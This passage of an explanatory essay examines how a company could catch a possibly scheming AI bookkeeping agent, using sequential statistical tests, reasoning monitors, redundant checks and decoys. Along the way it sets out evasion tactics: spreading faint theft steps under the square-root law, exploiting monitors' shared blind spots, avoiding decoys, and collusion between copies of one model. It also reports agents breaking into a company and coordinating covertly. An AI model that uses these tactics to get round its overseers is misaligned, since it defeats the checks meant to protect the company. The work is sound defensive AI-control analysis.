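2. After each action, add its score minus 0.25, the midpoint between the harmless and harmful averages.
3. If the total reaches 9.0, stop and raise an alarm.
4. If it falls to −4.6, stop and clear the agent.
5. Otherwise, go on to the next action.

The 0.25 comes from the ratio of the probabilities of a score x under the two explanations. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.5x − 0.125, which is half of x − 0.25. Wald's limits for the sum of these logarithms are ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.5 and ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.3, and doubling them gives the limits in the list.

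A fixed-length test would need about 52 steps to keep both risks this low. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs about 31 on average if the agent is harmful and 18 if it is honest. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer steps on average.

Adding up evidence can reveal harm that looks ordinary case by case. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered patients, many of them elderly, and a single death among elderly patients is rarely surprising. *Sequential probability ratio test* describes work by Spiegelhalter and colleagues showing that Wald's sequential test could have helped to identify him well before he was caught. However, the researchers knew where to look, and Shipman wasn't choosing his victims to defeat a statistical test.

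Wald's test also assumes that the agent is either harmful from the start or harmless throughout. An agent that began with honest work would usually be cleared after about 18 actions, and the test would stop watching. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for detecting a change that begins at an unknown time. It uses the same running total but never clears anyone:

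1. Start at zero.
2. After each action, add its score minus 0.25.
3. If the total is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold, here 8.

If the first five scores are 0.9, −0.8, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the totals are 0.65, 0, 0.85, 1.20 and 1.15. The second score would have taken the total to −0.40, so the monitor resets it to 0. Because the total never goes below 0, an agent can't use months of honest work to offset the scores from a later theft.

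With these settings, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 740 honest actions, the same rate as a threshold of 3 on single steps. CUSUM raises an alarm after about 29 consecutive harmful steps, while the single-step threshold takes about 161.

The condition "without a break" matters because a harmful step raises the total by 0.25 on average and an honest action lowers it by the same amount, so the total shows no upward trend if an agent alternates between them. The company can lower the 0.25, but then it has to raise the threshold to avoid more false alarms, and detection takes longer.

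A planner can also choose how faint its steps are. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) analyses an adversary that knows how often the defender allows false alarms. If the average time between false alarms is γ, the adversary does the most total damage by shifting the score by an amount proportional to 1/√γ. The delay before detection then grows in proportion to γ, so the damage, which is the shift times the delay, grows in proportion to √γ. If a company allows a quarter as many false alarms, such an adversary can therefore do about twice as much damage before an alarm. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) points out that the classical results on CUSUM don't apply to this adversary, because they treat the size of the shift as fixed.

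### The square root law

If the planner spreads its 20 harmful steps among 1,980 honest ones, the harmful steps still add 10 to the total, but random variation now has a standard deviation of about 45. At the same 2.7% false alarm rate, the sum catches the attack only about 4% of the time. A threshold on single steps does no better. To keep its false alarm rate over all 2,000 actions down to 2.7%, the company would have to raise that threshold to about 4.2, and it would catch the attack about 3% of the time.

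The number of harmful steps that random variation can conceal grows with the square root of total activity, because the variation grows at that rate.

| Total actions | Harmful steps at a 4% chance of an alarm | Share of all actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| 200,000 | 200 | 0.1% |
| 20,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.01% |

Under the square root law, the share of activity that is harmful goes to zero, but the amount stolen keeps rising. This is better news for a defender who cares about the share than for a company that cares about the amount.

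The square root law was first developed for steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking material such as digital pictures. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker studied a detector that combines evidence from many objects and found that the amount that can be hidden securely grows only as the square root of the number of objects. He also found that in many situations the hider should not spread the message over all the objects. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and colleagues tested the law against four detection methods, using messages and cover material of various sizes, and their measurements followed it closely.

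*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a similar law for radio. Alice wants to send Bob a message without Willie, the warden, noticing that she is transmitting at all. Bob and Willie both receive her signal mixed with random noise, and Alice and Bob share a secret code. If she uses the channel n times, she can send an amount of information proportional to √n while keeping Willie's test close to guessing. If the amount grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either Willie will almost certainly detect her or Bob won't be able to read the message reliably. Willie can detect her without knowing the code, just by measuring the average power on the channel.

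The reason is that evidence shrinks faster than the signal. In the scores example, a step with an average shift of d gives evidence proportional to d². Suppose the agent halves the shift and the harm of each step and takes twice as many steps. The total harm is the same, but each step gives a quarter of the evidence, so the total evidence halves. More generally, if the agent spreads harm H evenly over n actions, the total evidence is proportional to n × (H/n)², or H²/n. The total evidence therefore stays constant if H grows as √n.

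These results depend on assumptions that a company should check before using them.

- **The hiding is imperfect.** If harmful steps scored exactly the same as honest ones, adding up the scores would achieve nothing. Filler, Ker and Fridrich, in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, note that the capacity of perfect hiding grows in direct proportion to the cover. They consider perfect hiding unlikely for complex material such as digital media, because neither side knows the exact statistics of the cover.
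- **The defender knows what honest work looks like.** An error of 0.005 in the average honest score would add 10 to the total over 2,000 actions, as much as the whole attack.
- **Scores vary independently.** If they tend to rise and fall together, for example at the end of the month, random variation cancels out less and the sum becomes a weaker test.
- **The harm can be divided.** A thief can take money in small amounts, but an agent can't delete the only copy of a file a little at a time without someone being able to notice the damage.

 

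The first assumption is the least secure when the hider is an AI agent. Someone who hides a message in a photograph has to imitate a camera, but the bookkeeping agent writes the company's honest invoices itself, so it knows well what they look like. Axelsson also warns that when a system learns what behaviour is normal, an attacker may teach it to accept illegitimate activity. The company therefore needs evidence that the agent doesn't produce, such as a delivery record from the warehouse or a call to the supplier.

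*The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) calls the law a robust guide when used as a rule of thumb. It should probably be used the same way for agents, since nobody has shown that agents' suspicion scores behave like radio noise.

### What a defender can do about faint steps

Any test that adds up evidence requires linking actions to one agent. If the 20 harmful steps came from 20 different logins and the company kept a separate total for each, it would again be judging each step on its own, and its chance of catching the attack would fall from 62% to 12%.

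Grouping related actions also helps. Suppose the 2,000 actions concern 100 suppliers, with 20 actions each, and all the harmful ones concern the false supplier. If the company keeps a total for each supplier and holds the overall false alarm rate at 2.7%, it catches the attack about 11% of the time instead of 4%. A planner that expected this could spread the theft over several false suppliers, but it would have to register them all.

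Limiting the agent to 200 actions has a similar effect. If 20 of those actions are harmful, adding up the agent's scores has about an 11% chance of catching them. But the company would have to find others to do nine-tenths of the work, and if it used other copies of the same agent, it would need to add up their scores too.

These gains are small because each step still looks only slightly suspicious. A step that the agent can't disguise is much easier to catch. If releasing a large payment to a new supplier scores 5 on average, the threshold of 4.2 catches it 79% of the time, even among 2,000 actions. This is another reason to guard the steps close to the harm, where the agent has to move the money or the data. Designers can also add decoys that an agent doing honest work would never touch.

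### What written reasoning adds

An invoice from a fake supplier may look ordinary, but a sentence in which the agent explains why it registered that supplier would not. A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought could therefore give one very high suspicion score instead of many slightly raised ones. The chain of thought may also reveal the plan before the agent takes the first step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning for the intent to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. It warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that developers could lose the ability to do it through their own decisions.

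There is good evidence that access to a model's reasoning can help a monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which one model, the monitor, answered questions about another model's behaviour. Nobody had told the second model to hide anything. Monitors that could read its reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning was generally more informative.

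During 2026, however, developers became less confident that this would last. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By September, the system card reported much greater control. When OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5, among chains of thought of similar length. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concluded that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions.

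OpenAI based that conclusion largely on tests in which it told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, the model was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. This matters because a model planning a theft with many steps may need more reasoning than it can do without writing it down.

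It is uncertain how long this will remain true. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. It describes both as imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

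Seeing a model's reasoning can even make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it had only the actions and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, so the exact figures may not generalise. The two related models may share blind spots, or the reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for the logged actions, a danger that Brodsky (2026) also reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*.

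An admission in the reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent is stealing. If a thieving agent would reveal its plan in writing 90% of the time, and an honest agent never writes anything similar, reasoning with no admission reduces the chance to 0.1%. If a thieving agent would reveal its plan only 25% of the time, the chance falls only to about 0.75%. Exame reports that when Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints about test answers, the model mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one. Using a hint is very different from planning a theft, but the experiment shows that a model's reasoning can leave out something that affected its answer.

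A company can allow for this by using one monitor that checks only the actions and another that reads the reasoning, and investigating any alarm from either. In AISI's simulation, keeping every alarm raised on the actions alone would have held the share of missed violations to 19% or less, whatever the reasoning contained. The company would also have to investigate the false alarms from both monitors.

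## Whether separate checks miss the same things

When a company runs one monitor on an agent's actions and another on its reasoning, the second adds protection only if it catches thefts that the first misses. The formula multiplies the chances of getting past each check, which is correct only if the third premise holds, that the checks' misses coincide no more often than they would by chance.

### A shared blind spot

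Suppose three checks examine every payment and each catches 80% of the fraudulent ones. If the checks are independent, all three miss a fraudulent payment with probability 0.2^3, or 0.8%. Now suppose one fraud in ten falls in a blind spot that all three checks share, perhaps because they all rely on a supplier register that the agent itself maintains. Each check still catches 80% overall, so it must catch about 89% of the frauds outside the blind spot. All three then miss a fraudulent payment with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^3, or 10.1%.

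| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot | All miss, if the planner knows the blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 100% |

Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal whether they share a blind spot, because each catches 80% either way. Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help much, since the share of fraud that gets past all of them never falls below 10%. A planner that can find the blind spot will commit its fraud there, where no check will catch it, so its chance of success could be much higher than 10%.

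If the agent doesn't know where the checks' shared blind spot is, the blind spot matters less when the checks are weak. In the five-step theft with p = 0.3, a blind spot that covers one theft in ten raises the chance of success only from 17% to 22%. It matters more when a company has multiplied the miss rates of several strong checks to get a very small estimated chance of success.

### Programs written separately

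In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few fairly reliable programs make a very reliable system. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs do fail independently. Airbus was already using two such programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

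Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

Each program was right at least 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases. Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases, so a common teacher can't explain those failures.

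Many of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways. Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, and their answers were surprisingly similar.

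The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and did not claim that the method never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

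A model by Eckhardt and Lee explains why people who work separately still fail together: some inputs are hard for everyone. Two students who never speak to each other will both tend to fail the hardest question in an exam. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x, and let Q be the average of θ over all inputs. Two separately written programs then both fail with probability

Q² + Var(θ).

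The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so some correlation is almost unavoidable. In the payment example, Q is 0.2 and the variance is 0.071, so 11.1% of frauds get past both checks, instead of the 4% that would if the checks' misses were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same reasoning to systems that detect intruders. Two detectors, A and B, may find different attacks hard, so each has its own θ and its own average, and the variance becomes a covariance:

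P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if B tends to miss the same attacks as A. It is negative if each detector is strong where the other is weak, in which case the pair does better than two independent detectors would. Littlewood and Strigini note that in some software experiments, the covariance was much larger than the product term.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

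In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. In a million random cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

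Combining the programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while groups of three that voted failed on an average of 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The groups that did fail did so on about 416 cases on average and never on more than 419, although the worst single program had failed on 10,469. Voting removed most of the errors peculiar to one program and left about 419 cases that multiple programs seem to get wrong together.

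Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five, the share fell to 24%. Asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference, so a company can't expect much diversity from giving one model several prompts. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, and an AI planning an attack would have reason to look for such cases. Many of the models were small or old, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

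The same pattern appears when models answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers three sets of models, containing 349, 71 and 20 models. Pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models that chose at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so replacing two mediocre monitors with two excellent ones may reduce the number of attacks each misses but increase the share of those misses that they have in common.

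In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The last figure matters because a company can investigate whenever any one check flags a problem, without waiting for a majority to agree. By that standard, all fifteen models failed together on only 1.6% of the questions. Investigating every flag also means more false alarms. If three unrelated monitors each had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, together they would raise about 750 false alarms a year in the bookkeeping office, compared with 250 from one.

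Similar weaknesses may also affect the training that is supposed to keep a model from attempting harm in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes, which they define as conditions in which there is a non-negligible chance that a technique fails. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into how developers train models today:

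- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model rates them according to written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

 

Dung and Mai find that human feedback is open to five of the seven failure modes:

- the model's abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
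- the model learns early to pretend that it is aligned;
- training on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in general;
- judging a task is not much easier than doing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

 

The other two techniques are vulnerable to the same five problems, and also to collusion between AI systems. A developer that used all three techniques would therefore still have none that covers any of the five.

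Two of the more distinctive techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, only the last failure mode on the list clearly affects both.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They rely on argument rather than experiment, and they assess whether each technique is vulnerable to a failure mode without estimating how likely the failure is. Two techniques with the same five weaknesses might still fail on different occasions. But the comparison is a good reason not to treat several layers of similar training as independent protection.

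### When the attacker chooses

The experiments with programs and test questions measured unintentional mistakes on inputs that no attacker had chosen to exploit them. Littlewood and Strigini describe the main objection to relying on redundancy in security, which is that an attacker who can defeat one defence can easily defeat a second copy of it.

The objection also applies to measured correlation. The formula weights each attack by how often it occurs, but a planner decides that for itself. It will choose the attack most likely to pass both checks, so their performance on other attacks makes no difference. Two monitors could show no correlation in a million tests and still both miss the one action the planner uses.

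This is a good reason to distrust averages, but a second check can still help. An action gets past two checks only if both miss it, so adding a check can shrink the set of actions an attack can use but never enlarge it. The company should add the check that shrinks this set most, which may not be the one that performs best alone.

For example, monitors A and B each miss 10% of thefts that use a false supplier and 50% of thefts that change an existing supplier's bank details. Monitor C misses 50% of the first type and 20% of the second. If the two types are equally common, C is the worst of the three, because it misses 35% of thefts overall while A and B each miss 30%. The table assumes that the monitors' misses are independent within each type of theft.

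| Monitors | Both miss a false supplier | Both miss changed bank details | Average | Planner's best chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1% | 25% | 13% | 25% |
| A and C | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |

Replacing B with C, a monitor that is worse on average, cuts the planner's best chance from 25% to 10%. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about choosing intrusion detectors, and they urge testers to report results for each type of attack instead of one overall figure. They also give a limit that holds even if the detectors' misses aren't independent: for any type of attack, two detectors together miss no more than the better one misses alone. The planner's best chance is therefore at most 20% with A and C, compared with 50% with A and B. But these limits are averages within each type, and a planner may know which false suppliers are the hardest to spot.

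A smaller blind spot also takes longer to find. If one candidate action in ten gets past every check, an agent trying actions at random needs about ten attempts. If one in a thousand does, it needs about a thousand, and the failed attempts may raise alarms. Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers are uncertain about the systems they attack, so probabilities still apply to deliberate attacks. However, an agent that could predict which actions would pass the checks without trying them would not have this uncertainty, and shrinking the blind spot would do little to stop it unless the blind spot disappeared.

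Tests are better at showing that two checks miss the same attacks than at showing that they don't. If two checks often fail together in tests, a company shouldn't multiply their miss rates. If they rarely do, they may still share a small blind spot. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where software has to be extremely reliable. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in a million gets past both checks, a company would have to stage about three million attacks and have none get past both. Those attacks would also have to be the kinds that a planner would choose.

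### Getting past several checks at once

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI concluded in an August 2026 technical report that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another" across prevention, detection and mitigation. One reason to want independent controls is that an attacker would have to get past all of them at once. That is true of checks on a single step, such as a spending limit, a monitor and a human approver that all apply to the same payment. If their blind spots don't overlap, no fraudulent payment will get through, even if the attacker knows exactly how all three work.

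When an agent can deal with the checks one at a time over several steps, an attack can succeed even if the checks' blind spots don't overlap, because the agent can use a different one at each step. Choosing checks that miss different things works well on a single step, but it doesn't stop an agent that knows a way past every check it will face.

Independent checks along a route are still useful if the agent has to discover their blind spots. Suppose it has a 50% chance of finding a blind spot in any one check. If the same model checks all five steps of a theft, one blind spot may be enough to get past every check, so the agent's chance of success could be as high as 50%. If five unrelated checks guard the steps, the agent has to find five blind spots, and its chance is 0.5^5, or about 3%. For the same reason, the k-zero-day measure counts only distinct flaws.

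If a detector only examines what happens after an agent has got past the preventive controls, the agent can deal with the controls first and the detector afterwards. If the detector also monitors the attempt to get past the controls, the agent has to deal with both at once.

### One model in two jobs

Offices have long used separation of duties, which means no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. If the clerk who registers suppliers can't release payments, a dishonest clerk has to deceive or recruit a colleague.

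Recruiting an accomplice is difficult when one person's dishonesty is independent of another's. If 1% of clerks are willing to steal, both clerks are willing in only one pair in 10,000, and a clerk who proposes a theft will almost always be asking someone honest. If copies of one AI model perform both duties and share the same willingness to steal, a 1% chance that the model is willing means a 1% chance that both copies are. The copies might not even need to discuss the theft, since each could work out what the other would do.

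One in a hundred is the worst case, because copies with different instructions and documents may not act alike. Still, a company shouldn't assume that they will act independently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated through a message board that nobody had intended them to have.

Copies may also be poor at catching each other's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers software that AI models write, protect and test. A model that tends to produce a certain flaw probably doesn't recognise it as a flaw, so a copy is likely to overlook it too. Ghanem cites research by Panickssery and colleagues in which models acting as judges recognised and favoured their own work. One widely used standard for checking software requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, but Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all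 three requirements while using the same model. Ghanem says it is still a hypothesis that AI builders, defenders and testers from one model all fail together.

Ghanem proposes a test that a company could run on its own agent and checker. The company plants known frauds, some created by the agent's own model and some from other sources, and divides the checker's miss rate on the first group by its miss rate on the second. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the checker misses 60% of the frauds from the agent's model and 20% of the others, the ratio is 3. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes either model.

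Using a different developer's model for the second duty helps somewhat, though developers train their models on much of the same material. A fixed rule, such as one that blocks any invoice without a delivery record, doesn't share a model's assumptions, but it covers only the cases it was written for. A human reviewer probably has different blind spots from the agent, unless the reviewer reads the agent's recommendation first and adopts it. Ghanem therefore recommends that people form their own judgement before seeing the machine's.

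Separation still helps somewhat even between copies of the same model. If neither copy has all the permissions that the theft requires, the copies have to coordinate, and the company can restrict and record what passes between them.

### More checks and less care

Redundancy can also change how people behave. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Each guard may do less because they expect the others to act, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

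A moderate loss of care can cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of fraudulent payments. The company adds a second, and each now relies partly on the other. If each catches 55%, together they catch about 80%, so the company has gained nothing. If each catches 50%, together they catch 75%, which is worse than before. These totals assume that whether one reviewer misses a payment is independent of whether the other does.

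Research on automation gives some support to this concern. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people supervising reliable machines become complacent. The effect appears in experts as well as novices, and training doesn't reliably prevent it. Reviewers of a bookkeeping agent that is nearly always honest would be in much the same position.

The people who build software monitors can become complacent. Knight and Leveson reported arguments that each program in an N-version system could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting among the programs would make up the difference. Someone had suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. A company would make the same mistake if it added a third monitor and then tested the first two less thoroughly.

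Planting fraudulent payments at irregular intervals would give reviewers a reason to stay alert, since they would sometimes find something, and would let the company learn how often all its checks miss the same payment.

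## Tripwires and decoys along the route

A company can plant things for the agent to find, just as it can plant fraudulent payments for its reviewers. A tripwire is an object or permission that an agent doing honest work would never touch, so touching it raises an alarm. In the bookkeeping office, it could be an account for a nonexistent supplier, or a password in a file that no task requires the agent to open.

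Security engineers call a fake machine a decoy or honeypot, and they call fake data, such as a planted login, a honeytoken. The survey *Deception Techniques In Computer Security* quotes Spitzner's 2003 definition of a honeytoken as a resource "whose value lies in the unauthorized use of that resource". An outside intruder has no authorization, so any use they make of a honeytoken is unauthorized. But the bookkeeping agent is allowed to open every supplier account, so the company has to define its tripwires as actions that no legitimate bookkeeping task would require.

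A tripwire goes off without any judgement about whether an action looks suspicious, which a monitor relies on. Any request to change a decoy supplier's bank details sets off the alarm, however well the agent has written it. A tripwire alone doesn't stop the action, whereas a barrier such as a payment ceiling does so even if no one is alerted. The company can combine the two by suspending the agent's login as soon as it touches a decoy.

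### Why few of the alarms are false

Suppose the agent touches a decoy by mistake during honest work once in ten years, or once in 2.5 million actions. If it attempts one theft a year and the decoys catch only one attempt in ten, half of the alarms are real. The ordinary checks in the earlier example flagged far more of the theft, but only 38% of their alarms were real, even at a false alarm rate of 0.001%.

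The company can test whether honest work avoids the decoys. If an agent it has good reason to trust takes 250,000 actions in a year without setting off an alarm, the false alarm rate is below about 0.0012% per action, with 95% confidence.

It should run this test, because AI agents may open more things they don't need than clerks do. In one experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a legitimate agent already had the correct key for its task, but it opened a page it didn't need, found a decoy key that looked like a leak, used it instead and lost its access. This was a single run with a small model, so it gives no false alarm rate. But a decoy that looks useful for ordinary work can attract an honest agent, so the best decoys are probably those that would look useful only to a thief.

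### A decoy has to be on the route

Suppose the company has 1,000 supplier accounts, 100 of them decoys, and a thief touches five accounts at random. It avoids every decoy with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so the decoys catch it 41% of the time. If it recognises and avoids 80 of the decoys, it chooses among 920 accounts, 20 of them decoys, and is caught 10% of the time.

| Share of decoys the thief recognises | Caught if it touches 1 account | 5 accounts | 20 accounts |
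| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 5% | 24% | 66% |
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 6% |

Decoys therefore work best against a thief that has to look around and can't tell them from real accounts. A planner touches as few accounts as it can. The two-step theft needs only the account of the supplier whose payment the agent diverts, so the decoys would lower its chance of success from 36% to about 32%. The five-step theft uses a supplier that the agent registers itself, so it touches no decoys and succeeds 17% of the time. About 53% of the accounts would have to be decoys before the planner would do better with the five-step theft. Adding more decoys after that would have no effect.

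Ghifiardi's experiments show the importance of placement. In two exploratory sessions, an AI agent attacking a simulated records service ignored every decoy beside its route, because a real key lay exposed and already gave it what it needed. In a larger experiment with a different model, Ghifiardi compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each:

- With the real key exposed, the agent took the protected records in all 20 sessions.
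- With the key removed, it never took them.
- With a decoy key in place of the real one, it also never took them, but it used the decoy in 19 sessions and the service cut it off.

Removing the exposed key accounted for all of the prevention, and the decoy added detection. Ghifiardi, an independent researcher working alone, used small models and one artificial target, and the agent in the larger experiment was told which pages to visit. The experiment is better evidence that a decoy works when the agent has to pass it than that a capable agent would fall for one.

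It is particularly hard to make a good decoy for an agent that works inside the company. The agent in the two-step theft needs a supplier that the company owes money. A fake supplier with no invoices is useless to it, while one with regular invoices would come up in honest work and set off false alarms. The agent also does the honest work, so it can see which accounts that work never involves. The company could use accounts that another department appears to handle, or plant a permission instead, such as an override that seems to release payments without a second signature. An honest agent would have no use for the override, but one trying to steal in fewer steps might.

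### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes a large controlled test of decoys against skilled people. Professional red teamers tried to break into a simulated company network of 50 real machines. The researchers split the testers into four groups, based on whether 50 decoys were added and whether they were warned that there might be deception on the network. The decoys answered network scans almost exactly as real machines would but rejected every login and attack.

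Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed a full day's attack by 123 of the 139 testers and excluded the other 16, mainly because of problems with data collection or a late start.

| Group | Testers | Successful attacks reported per tester | Testers who took valuable files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 9 |
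| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 2 |

Testers who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successes. Warning testers about decoys when there were none had no statistically significant effect, although some of those testers blamed their failures on decoys. One wrote that they spent most of the day "going down rabbit holes".

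Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. But half the machines were decoys, so five chosen at random would have included at least one 97% of the time. Of the commands that named a particular machine's address, 52% named a decoy, about what random choice would produce. The testers apparently could not tell decoys from real machines. Only one correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys.

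The warning changed how the testers behaved around the decoys. Warned testers set off their first alarm after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers, and they set off more alarms in total. But only 11 of the 30 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned testers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception, and one of those testers later wrote of having wasted a lot of time looking for it.

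Some of the numbers warrant caution. The difference in stolen files narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The paper compares many measures and leaves out most of the comparisons that showed no significant difference. It also gives an average of 1.4 successful attacks for the two decoy groups combined, which is lower than the average for either group. This may reflect how the researchers removed outliers.

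The conditions also differed from a real attack. The testers had one day, while more than half of them said their usual engagements last a week or more. Nobody was defending the network, and being caught had no consequences. The network had no ordinary users either, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. On the other hand, the decoys were simple, and the researchers expect more realistic ones to work better.

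The biggest difference from the bookkeeping office is that the testers had to explore. They began with a foothold on a network they didn't know, and even a routine scan would touch decoys. An agent that already has access to the supplier list and the payment system has much less reason to explore.

### Detection and deterrence

Decoys can also deter an attack without detecting anyone. A planner that knows decoys exist but can't identify them may decide that stealing isn't worth the risk. Suppose it must touch five accounts and estimates a 41% chance of being caught. It does better to hold back if its loss from being caught would be more than 1.4 times its gain from succeeding. If it could recognise 80% of the decoys, the loss would have to be nearly nine times the gain.

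Deterrence depends on what the planner believes. If it thought that three accounts in ten were decoys, it would estimate an 83% chance of being caught, and it would hold back even if the loss from being caught were only about a fifth of the gain from success. Defenders have used this effect. In describing their study's design, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues mention fake honeypots, which are real systems made to look like traps so that attackers stay away.

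According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, 90% of organizations prefer not to advertise their decoys, although there is evidence that attackers who know about them become less confident.

A deterred agent does no harm, but the company learns nothing about its aims. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent would steal if it could, and that any theft would attempt all five touches and go unnoticed unless it set off an alarm. If the agent doesn't know about the decoys, a year without an alarm lowers the estimate to about 0.6%. If the agent does know, and knowing would deter a thief, the estimate stays at 1%. A company that took the lack of alarms as proof of honesty might remove the decoys or give the agent more permissions, and a deterred agent could then steal.

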